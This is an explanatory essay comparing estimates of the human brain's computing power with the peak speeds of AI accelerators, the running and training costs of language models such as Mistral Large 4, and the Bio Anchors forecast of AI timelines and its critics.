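Giving several estimates the same number of synapses and the same firing rate shows how much of their disagreement comes from those inputs. Suppose the brain has 2 × 10^14 synapses, each receiving 0.5 spikes per second, for a total of 10^14 synaptic events per second. Three of the estimates then change as follows:

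- Tegmark's falls from 10^15 to 10^14.
- Merkle's falls from 10^16 to 10^14.
- Bostrom's falls from 2.5 × 10^17 to 5 × 10^14.

The largest estimate was 250 times the smallest and is now five times the smallest. The factor of five remains because Bostrom counts 5 bits per signal, while the other two estimates use one operation. If he also counted one operation, all three estimates would be identical.

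The choice of common inputs affects the size of the estimates but not the ratios between them. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives typical baseline rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second, based on recordings from the human cortex and hippocampus, mostly in patients. Using 4 instead of 0.5 would make all three estimates eight times larger.

Even with the same inputs, Freitas's estimate becomes 1.6 × 10^12 and Kurzweil's 2005 estimate becomes 10^17, 64,000 times as large. A factor of 64 comes from Freitas's conversion of bits to FLOPs. The remaining factor of 1,000 is a real disagreement about neurons, since Kurzweil included 1,000 calculations per synaptic event to cover non-linear interactions in dendrites. He meant his estimate as an upper limit for simulating a person closely enough to reproduce their personality.

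### Why agreement between them is weak evidence

Tegmark, Merkle and Bostrom all assume that one simple operation or a few bits can represent a spike's effect at a synapse, so their estimates would agree this closely no matter how the brain worked. Carlsmith makes the same point about the whole group of estimates, saying that none of them is a good guide if the basic approach is wrong.

Later papers often reuse an existing number, which can make it look better supported than it is. For example, the 10^15 in Shiller's paper and the 10^15 in Carlsmith's report are the same estimate. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* takes its 10^16 from a literature that it says ranges from 10^15 to 10^17, and adds that including dendrites, glia and slower chemical signals would raise the estimate by orders of magnitude.

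Merkle's energy-based estimate is a better check because it doesn't count synapses. In an axon with an insulating sheath, a spike jumps between gaps in the sheath about a millimetre apart, and he calculated that each jump uses 5 × 10^-15 joules. If the brain has 10 watts available for this, it can power 2 × 10^15 jumps per second. To convert jumps to synapse operations, he argued that a person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds, during which a signal travels about 100 millimetres and passes at most 100 synapses. That is at most one synapse per millimetre, so the brain could perform at most 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second.

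Merkle's conversion of one synapse per millimetre of axon is far too low. Lennie's figures of 17,500 synapses and 100 millimetres of axon per neuron imply 175 per millimetre. But they also imply that a spike uses about 160 times as much energy per millimetre as Merkle calculated, so the two errors almost cancel. Merkle's result is still about 17 times Lennie's central figure of 1.2 × 10^14 events per second for the whole brain, mainly because he assigns all 10 watts to axons. In Lennie's calculation, little more than a tenth of the neocortex's energy is left for reversing the ion flows that spikes cause.

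Another method starts with the retina, whose function neuroscientists understand unusually well, and scales up to the brain. Merkle assumed that each of the million axons in the optic nerve carries the result of a 100-addition computation 100 times per second. That is 10^10 additions per second for the retina. The brain has 100 to 10,000 times as many nerve cells, which gives 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. Moravec assumed ten computations per second instead of 100 and got 10^9 calculations per second for the retina, which he scaled up to 10^14 for the brain.

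These calculations cover only part of what the retina does. Carlsmith notes that it also anticipates motion, signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear, and adapts to different levels of light. Neural networks trained to predict the responses of retinal cells need far more computation, about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina. Scaling these figures up by 10^3 to 10^6, the range suggested by the retina's share of the brain's mass, neurons, synapses and energy, gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Applying the same scaling to Moravec's figure gives 10^12 to 10^15. Estimates based on the retina can therefore differ by eight orders of magnitude, depending on how closely the model has to match it.

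AI Impacts estimates 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s from the amount of communication in the brain. It measures communication in synaptic events, then multiplies by the ratio of computation to communication in eight supercomputers. This is the usual formula with about 530 FLOPs per synaptic event, rather than a separate method. The 530 figure comes from the supercomputers, which may have little in common with synapses.

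A physical limit provides the most independent check. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If matching the brain takes no more than one FLOP per bit erased, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough.

Physics doesn't guarantee that last step, because some computations need many FLOPs but don't have to erase any bits. Several physicists and computer scientists whom Carlsmith consulted still thought it very likely that the limit holds for the brain. One cortical spike releases 10 to 100 billion times the thermal energy scale that sets Landauer's minimum, so the brain's components don't seem to operate anywhere near that minimum. The limit makes the highest estimates unlikely, but it doesn't help us choose between 10^14 and 10^20.

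### Which assumptions matter most?

Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for synaptic transmission spans four orders of magnitude, one from the number of synapses, one from the spike rate and two from the FLOPs per event. The total reaches either end only if all three factors are at that end of their own ranges, which is unlikely if they are independent.

Suppose each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale. If a, b and c are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, then:

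**log₁₀(total FLOP/s) = 13 + a + b + 2c**

The total is less than x orders of magnitude above the minimum with probability x³/12, for x up to 1. Setting this to 5% gives x = 0.84. The distribution is symmetrical, so 90% of outcomes fall between 10^13.8 and 10^16.2. The top of that range is about 200 times the bottom, compared with 10,000 times for the full range.

The number of FLOPs per event accounts for two-thirds of the variance on this scale, and the number of synapses and the spike rate account for a sixth each. If we knew the number of synapses and the spike rate exactly, the middle 90% of outcomes would still span a 63-fold range, compared with a 23-fold range if we knew only the FLOPs per event exactly.

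The factors aren't fully independent, and because synapses and spikes share an energy supply, the extremes are even less likely. A more serious problem is that the range for FLOPs per event is a judgement. Carlsmith describes his low and high values as neither principled nor fully independent. The 90% therefore reflects how his ranges combine, not the chance that the true figure lies between 10^13.8 and 10^16.2.

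The calculation also leaves out choices about the model's structure, which can have much larger effects. The second column of the next table gives the factor by which each choice increases the part of the estimate it affects.

| Choice | Increase |
|---|---|
| Individual molecules instead of spiking neurons | 10^24 |
| A seven-layer network for each neuron instead of the Izhikevich model | 1.5 million |
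| Concentrations of metabolites instead of spiking neurons | 1 million |
| Updating every synapse each millisecond instead of at each spike | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| The smallest network that imitates a detailed neuron instead of the Izhikevich model | 170 to 850 |
| 100 FLOPs per synaptic event instead of 1 | 100 |
| 10^15 synapses instead of 10^14 | 10 |
| 1 spike per second instead of 0.1 | 10 |
| Including the cerebellum | up to 5 |

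The number of synapses and the firing rate, the two factors that neuroscientists can try to measure, are among the smallest sources of disagreement. Better measurements would therefore do little to reconcile an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s with one of 10^21, because people who reach such different estimates disagree about which processes a model has to include.

Carlsmith lists many ways in which the necessary figure could be higher than his range, including finer time steps, complicated dendrites and elaborate chemistry at synapses. These possibilities aren't independent. For example, simple models are probably either good enough for both synapses and dendrites or inadequate for both. It is therefore more likely that none of the possibilities is right, and also that several are, than it would be if they were independent, so the length of the list doesn't ensure that at least one is right.

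### The burden of proof

Some experts start from biological complexity and others from simple models, and the two groups give different reasons. Stephen Larson of OpenWorm told Carlsmith that, given so much uncertainty, one should focus on the worst case, meaning the most conservative estimate of the computation needed. Erik De Schutter argues that evolution adds complexity rather than simplifying, so we have no reason to expect the tidy design an engineer would choose.

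Markus Meister, who studies the retina, starts from simple models, though he accepts that the brain could in theory rely on complex chemical computations in its protein circuits. He points out that synapses are noisy and that the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent the same variable, probably because one neuron can't do it reliably. Silicon doesn't have this problem, so a computer may need far fewer units. Recordings give this view some support. Wärnberg and Kumar wrote in 2017 that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons.

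More data alone might not resolve the disagreement between estimates. Jonas and Kording had full access to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, but the neuroscience methods they applied failed to recover its known organisation. Researchers can also inspect every weight in an artificial neural network and still struggle to explain how it performs its task.

The microprocessor study doesn't support either side. If researchers can't use these methods to find the right level of description in a simple chip, they could also miss a simple description of the brain or a piece of chemistry that matters. Failing to find either one is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't exist.

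Estimating computing power by counting parts can give a figure that is far too high. In Carlsmith's example, Nvidia's V100 chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second, so counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times less. Simulations of the 6502 processor show a similar gap. One program that simulated every transistor in the 1-megahertz chip ran at 1 kilohertz on a 1-gigahertz computer, so each simulated cycle took a million of the computer's cycles.

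No one has established that neurons and synapses are the right parts of the brain to compare with transistors, since neurons contain smaller working parts, such as ion channels and proteins. If neurons and synapses are like transistors, counting them overstates what the brain can do. An estimate at the wrong level can also be too low if a model at that level couldn't do the brain's tasks at all.

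Neuroscience's past errors are some reason for caution about simple models. Eric Jonas told Carlsmith that the field has a history of over-optimism, and that researchers are too quick to believe the brain is doing whatever is currently popular in machine learning. Neuroscientists also widely accepted for a long time that glia outnumber neurons by ten to one, but the ratio turned out to be roughly one to one. Adam Marblestone, by contrast, thinks it very unlikely that the field rests on a fundamental mistake.

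Carlsmith distinguishes how to do neuroscience from how to bet on what it will eventually find. A researcher can reasonably keep a detail in a model until an experiment shows that it is unnecessary. Someone who needs an estimate today has to judge how likely the detail is to be necessary, and requiring proof from only one side would bias the estimate. This distinction doesn't resolve the dispute, but it is a good reason to express an estimate as probabilities.

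### Carlsmith's probabilities

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He puts the probability that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required below 10%. He finds the arguments for figures below his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s stronger than those for figures above it.

The table shows his more detailed probabilities for the minimum FLOP/s needed by a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse. Each unit and connection must play roughly the same role in performing tasks as its counterpart in the brain.

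| FLOP/s needed | Probability | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10^13 | about 15% | Needs fewer synaptic events than he assumes, or less than one FLOP for each |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | about 30% | One FLOP per event and simple neuron models, with little left for dendrites and learning |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | about 30% | Leaves room for learning, synaptic filtering and neurons as complex as the Hodgkin–Huxley model |
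| 10^17 to 10^21 | about 20% | Large networks for single neurons, or important changes at synapses in every time step |
| More than 10^21 | about 5% | Conflicts with arguments from the brain's energy use |

His median is around 10^15 FLOP/s. The table gives a 45% chance that 10^15 or less is enough for a model that represents every neuron and synapse. His conclusion that 10^15 is more likely than not enough covers any method of doing the brain's tasks, including methods that need less computation.

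Carlsmith puts 40% of his probability outside the range 10^13 to 10^17, while the simple sensitivity calculation gives no results outside it. The difference seems reasonable, since the calculation varies only the inputs of one model and Carlsmith also allows for the model being wrong.

Carlsmith's probabilities are one person's judgements, and he says they kept shifting even in the final stages of the work. He didn't try to interview a representative sample of experts, and he thinks the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to lower figures, which would be a reason to move some probability upwards. Later evidence about dendrites is a reason to move some downwards. One of his two main reasons for the range from 10^17 to 10^21 was the size of the networks then needed to imitate a neuron, and much smaller ones have since proved sufficient. His other main reason, that synapses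 may change in important ways between spikes, is as hard to rule out as it was in 2020.

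## How do the estimates compare with AI chips and AI models?

A single current AI chip has a peak speed above Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, but peak speed doesn't account for the limits of the chip's memory. Some AI models that write useful software run on about a hundredth of Carlsmith's estimate, not counting the computation used to train them.

### Peak speed

AI companies train and run their models on accelerators, chips that do many multiplications and additions at once. The table compares three generations of NVIDIA accelerators with the MI455X, which AMD launched in July 2026. Speeds are in units of 10^15 FLOP/s.

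| Chip | 4-bit | 8-bit | 16-bit | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | – | 2.0 | 1.0 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Blackwell (in the GB200) | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 186 | 8 |
| Rubin | 35 | 17.5 | 4 | 288 | 19.2 |
| MI455X | 40.3 | 20.1 | 5 | 432 | 23.3 |

For the NVIDIA chips, the table gives dense rates, which count only the operations the chip performs. Makers often advertise higher "sparse" rates, which assume that some weights are zero in a regular pattern and also count the multiplications the chip skips. For Rubin at 4 bits, NVIDIA lists 50 × 10^15 FLOP/s sparse and 35 × 10^15 FLOP/s dense. For the H100, NVIDIA lists only sparse rates, so the table halves them. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell* gives dense rates for one Blackwell GPU, and they agree with NVIDIA's figures for a pair. Shiller lists 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the B200 at 16 bits, which is almost twice the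 dense rate in the table, so it is probably a sparse rate.

Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate for synapses. At 8 bits, the number of chips whose peak speeds add up to each estimate is:

| Chip | 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 51 |
| Blackwell | 0.002 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Rubin | 0.0006 | 0.06 | 6 |
| MI455X | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 5 |

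With 16-bit numbers, the H100 and Blackwell chip counts double and the other two roughly quadruple. At either precision, 10^13 FLOP/s is about 1% or less of an H100's peak, and a single rack of 72 Rubin chips has a combined peak well above 10^17 FLOP/s.

If the brain performs 10^21 FLOP/s, most data centres still can't match it. NVIDIA specifies 40,000 Rubin chips for a 100-megawatt site, with a combined peak of 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. That would match 700,000 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, but less than one at 10^21. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the site would use about 140 watts for each brain it matched, seven times the brain's own 20 watts.

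### Storing and moving the weights

The number of chips needed can be much higher if they also have to hold the synaptic weights. Storing 10^14 weights at one byte each takes 100 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s, 540 Blackwells, 350 Rubins or 230 MI455Xs. If the brain has 10^15 synapses, each of those numbers is ten times larger. At an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the arithmetic would therefore take about 6% of a Rubin chip, while storing the weights would take hundreds of Rubin chips.

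The speed at which a chip can read the weights from memory is a separate constraint. To keep its arithmetic units busy at 8 bits, a Rubin chip has to use each byte it fetches in about 900 operations. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* notes that bandwidth per FLOP usually falls from one generation of chips to the next, and that the MI455X is a rare exception. AI companies get around the problem by processing many users' requests together, so the chip fetches a weight once and applies it to all of them. A simulated brain couldn't do this, because no other brain has the same weights. Each weight it fetched would be used for one synaptic event, which takes perhaps 1 to 100 FLOPs.

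Fetching one byte for each of 10^14 synaptic events per second takes 100 terabytes per second, the full bandwidth of about five Rubin chips. Also fetching the target neuron's address and updating its running total might raise this to 16 bytes per event, which would take 83 chips. The 350 chips needed to hold the weights have more than enough bandwidth for that, at least in theory. A program that read every weight once per millisecond would need about 5,200 chips.

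Real programs also run much slower than a chip's peak speed. The LineShine brain simulation ran at 1.1% of its machine's peak. At that percentage, reaching 10^15 FLOP/s would take about five Rubin chips, and reaching 10^17 FLOP/s would take about 520.

### What does it cost to run a model?

A language model produces text one token (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time. For each token, the model multiplies every active parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a sum, which takes 2 FLOPs per parameter.

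Mistral (2026) lists 52 billion active parameters for Mistral Large 4, out of 1.05 trillion in total. The gap is so large because the model is a mixture of experts: most of its parameters belong to 128 subnetworks, and only four of these, plus a shared one, work at each step, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. (For the preview version of early October, ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported 49 billion active parameters.) The running cost is then:

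- 52 billion parameters × 2 FLOPs = 1.04 × 10^11 FLOPs per token
- 1.04 × 10^11 FLOPs × 100 tokens per second = 1.04 × 10^13 FLOP/s

This sum leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares the current token with earlier ones and combines information from them. The arithmetic for attention grows with the length of the context, meaning all the text the model is taking into account:

**attention FLOPs per token = 4 × layers × width × tokens in the context**

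If a model of this size has 60 layers and an attention width of 8,192, each earlier token adds about 2 million FLOPs to the computation for a new token. Attention increases that computation by 2% with 1,000 tokens of context, doubles it with about 50,000, and multiplies it by about 20 with a million, the most that Mistral Large 4 accepts. At 100 tokens per second, a million-token context requires 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Many models reduce this by limiting some layers to part of the context.

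Long contexts also take up memory, since the model stores results for every earlier token and reads them back for each new one. The blog post *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026) lists generating text with a large amount of these stored results among the jobs that benefit from faster memory.

The chips that run Mistral Large 4 can do far more arithmetic than one user needs. According to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, the model takes up about 610 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits, and Mistral asks for four B200 or B300 chips to run it. Four Blackwell chips have a 4-bit peak of about 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, roughly 4,000 times the computation needed to run the model at 100 tokens per second. A single user couldn't use all of this capacity, because the chips have to read about 30 gigabytes of active parameters for every token. With 32 terabytes per second of bandwidth, they can read the parameters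 about 1,000 times per second, which uses less than 0.3% of their peak arithmetic.

Chips do much more useful arithmetic per second when they serve many users at once. NVIDIA reports more than 5 million tokens per second per megawatt for the previous model, Mistral Large 3, with each user getting 40 tokens per second. With the model's 41 billion active parameters, that is 4.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s per megawatt. If each Blackwell chip and its share of the supporting equipment draw 2 kilowatts, a megawatt powers 500 chips, and they do useful arithmetic at about 8% of their peak 4-bit rate.

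The estimates can also be converted to prices. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens, which take about 10^17 FLOPs to generate with a short context. An hour of brain activity at 10^15 FLOP/s is 3.6 × 10^18 FLOPs, or about $73 worth of output. The same hour would cost 73 cents at 10^13 FLOP/s and $7,300 at 10^17.

### Why do models need so little?

Mistral Large 4 runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, which is the bottom of Carlsmith's range. It uses its parameters a total of about 5 × 10^12 times per second, compared with 10^14 synaptic events per second in the brain. It has about a hundredth as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

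It still does a lot of work that people train for years to do. In October 2026, Mistral reported that the model completed 41% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which it carries out by typing commands into a terminal. On FrontierCode 2.0, which assesses whether a program's maintainers would accept the model's changes, it scored 19.7%, the highest of the open-weight models in the comparison. It also scored 51% on an index of how well models find, reproduce and fix security flaws. Mistral chose which results to publish, but the tests came from other organisations.

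Some models are stronger than Mistral Large 4. Graders who compared answers to coding requests without knowing which model wrote them preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Mistral Large 4 in 78% of cases. Anthropic doesn't publish how many active parameters Claude Opus 5.5 has, so nobody outside the company can do the same calculation for it.

This kind of work may need less than 10^15 FLOP/s. The brain estimate covers everything a person can do, including seeing, moving and learning. Mistral Large 4 has no body to control, and its weights stay fixed while it runs, so the compute used to run it includes none for learning. Carlsmith's figure is also an amount that would probably be enough, not a minimum, so a model that needs less doesn't contradict it. The model's results are evidence against the stronger claim that expert work on text takes at least 10^17 FLOP/s by any method.

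The model does less than a brain, and the abilities it lacks might need the other 99% of the computation. It fails most of the tasks in Terminal-Bench and about four-fifths of those in FrontierCode, and a professional programmer also has to work out what a client wants, remember last month's decisions and learn from mistakes. But failing a task is poor evidence that a model lacks computing power. Mistral Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench rose from 28% to 41% after three more weeks of training, while it used 30% fewer output tokens and its reported active parameters hardly changed. The earlier version had nearly enough arithmetic per token to do the additional tasks but lacked the right weights.

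Comparing rates can also mislead, because a rate doesn't measure how many FLOPs a task takes in total. At the speed a person speaks, about three tokens per second, Mistral Large 4 would need only 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s, which makes the gap with the brain even larger. But models often write and read far more than a person would for the same task. On one set of coding tasks, current models use millions of tokens per task. If a task takes 10 million tokens and the model processes each one once, it does about 10^18 FLOPs, which a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would do in 17 minutes. If a programmer would need two hours, the brain does seven times as much computation as the model, rather than a hundred times as much. The true gap may be wider, since the model has already processed many of those tokens and can reuse the stored results.

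The model is supposed to handle more than 160 languages, which no person can do. This breadth mostly reflects how much it has stored and how much text it learned from. In a mixture of experts, developers can add subnetworks that let the model store more knowledge without adding arithmetic per token. So a model can store far more knowledge than any person while doing much less computation per second than a brain.

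These explanations are compatible, and it is hard to say how much each contributes. The improvement from training alone makes it likely that a well-trained model needs less than 10^15 FLOP/s for tasks done entirely in text.

### A lifetime of computation

Training a model is a very different job from running one, so it makes sense to compare training with the brain's computation over a lifetime. In a billion seconds, or almost 32 years, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does 10^24 FLOPs. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOPs over the same period.

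According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOPs. That is a tenth of what a brain would perform in a lifetime at the central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. As of September 2025, the largest estimate that the research group Epoch AI had published for a training run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, which equals 500 lifetimes at 10^15 FLOP/s, or five at 10^17.

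Smaller training runs also exceed the central figure. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per active parameter for each token, so a model with 52 billion active parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would need 9.4 × 10^24 FLOPs, or about nine lifetimes of brain computation at the central figure. The token count is only an example, but it isn't excessive, since NVIDIA compares its systems on a training run of 100 trillion tokens.

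Most of the difference comes from data. Someone who read 250 words per minute for eight hours a day would read about 1.4 billion words in 32 years, or roughly 1.9 billion tokens. The model in the example was trained on 16,000 times as much text. The human word count doesn't include the sights, sounds and results of their own actions that people also take in, or the way evolution has already shaped the brain they start with.

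Developers have therefore repeatedly used more computation than the brain is estimated to perform in a lifetime, without producing a system that can do everything a person can. Either that estimate is much too low, or the brain learns by methods that use computation and data more efficiently than current training does. The second explanation seems more likely, given how little text people need to learn a language.

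### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used brain estimates in 2020 to forecast when AI would reach roughly human ability. Her report is usually known as Bio Anchors because it compared the computation needed for training with several biological quantities, or anchors. These included the computation a brain does in a lifetime and the computation all animal brains did during evolution.

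Her main anchors started with the brain's FLOP/s. Cotra assumed that a sufficiently capable model would need about 10^16 FLOP/s to run, ten times Carlsmith's central estimate, and worked out what it would take to train a model of that size. In simplified form:

**training FLOPs = model's FLOP/s × seconds per example × number of examples**

The seconds per example depend on how long the model has to act before its performance can be measured. If training takes 10^14 examples of one second each, a model that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s needs 10^30 FLOPs of training, or 3.6 × 10^33 if each example lasts an hour. Cotra considered horizons from seconds to years and gave each anchor a weight.

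She then projected how quickly the available computation would grow, counting both the hardware developers could buy and the better algorithms that would let them do more with it. Her forecast was the date when the available computation would pass the required amount, and it centred on the 2050s.

The brain figure affects that date less than one might expect. If effective computation grows 3.6-fold per year, a tenfold error in the training requirement shifts the date by 1.8 years, and the full range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s shifts it by only about seven years. If larger models also need proportionally more examples, a tenfold error in the brain figure becomes a hundredfold error in the training requirement, which doubles these shifts.

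### How the forecast fared

By 2022 Cotra had moved her own estimate to about 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended her model to let AI speed up AI research, which brought its median date forward from 2053 to 2043.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in February 2026 that the forecast got most things right but had one badly wrong input. He relied on a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold per year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were fairly close on spending and the price of computation. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 30% per year when it was about 200%.

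Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly on one paper about image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than the paper found, and said she had spent less time on this input than on the others. Later research showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on an easy one like matching AlexNet. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the model gave 2030.

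That result shows how sensitive the date is to growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had already complained that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of distributions. The result doesn't validate the model, since nobody yet knows the right answer, and Alexander's main support for 2030 is that it matches what people in the field now expect. Cotra's report gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the current median.

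Other critics rejected the method itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky didn't trust the anchors, and he expected new paradigms that no projection of existing trends would capture. He also argued that if current methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones sooner. Alexander thinks no such paradigm shift had occurred by early 2026, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the model looked complicated but depended on one or two guesses, mainly about Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips. He also pointed out that there was little support for the figure for algorithmic progress.

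*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of about two, because some of the errors cancel, but not when one of the guesses has no connection to the real quantity. Its main example is the evolutionary anchor, in which nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the brain-based anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The post argues that if a process produces absurd values at both ends, the values in the middle deserve little trust.

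The post also argues that models changed the trend Cotra relied on by using more computation while answering, not only in training. Its supporting figure for GPT-5's training comes from a chatbot, so it is weak evidence. A commenter replies that this extra computation quickly becomes more expensive than hiring people, which limits how far it can change the trend.

The dispute matters partly because the forecast may have influenced Open Philanthropy's funding. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* claims that its 2020 position on timelines seemed to centre on Cotra's estimate, and that mistaken beliefs of this kind controlled funding. The post includes a request for readers to correct this account if it is wrong.

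The critics' objection to the evolutionary anchor is convincing, but it only partly applies to the brain-based anchors. A human brain performs the tasks in question, so its computation is relevant in a way that a nematode's isn't. Their weak step is inferring the computation needed to train a model from the computation needed to run it. Neuroscience can't determine the training computation, because that depends on the learning algorithm.

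### Why matching the hardware gives no date

Hardware matched the brain on most estimates long before any AI model could do expert work. The K computer passed 10^15 FLOP/s in 2011, but no program at the time could use it to fix a software bug on request. That much computing has since become far cheaper, and algorithms have also improved. By Epoch's figures, algorithmic progress made each FLOP of training about three times as useful every year, which compounds to a factor of 243 over five years, even on the same chips.

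A forecast therefore needs to cover what a developer can train, and at what cost, as well as what a computer can run. It also needs to define which abilities count as human-level. According to Alexander, models could already do most tasks that take people seconds by February 2026 and were progressing toward tasks that take a day. The date of human-level AI may already have passed if the term means doing short text tasks, but it could still be years away if the term means learning any job as a person does, even though the brain's FLOP/s is the same in both cases.
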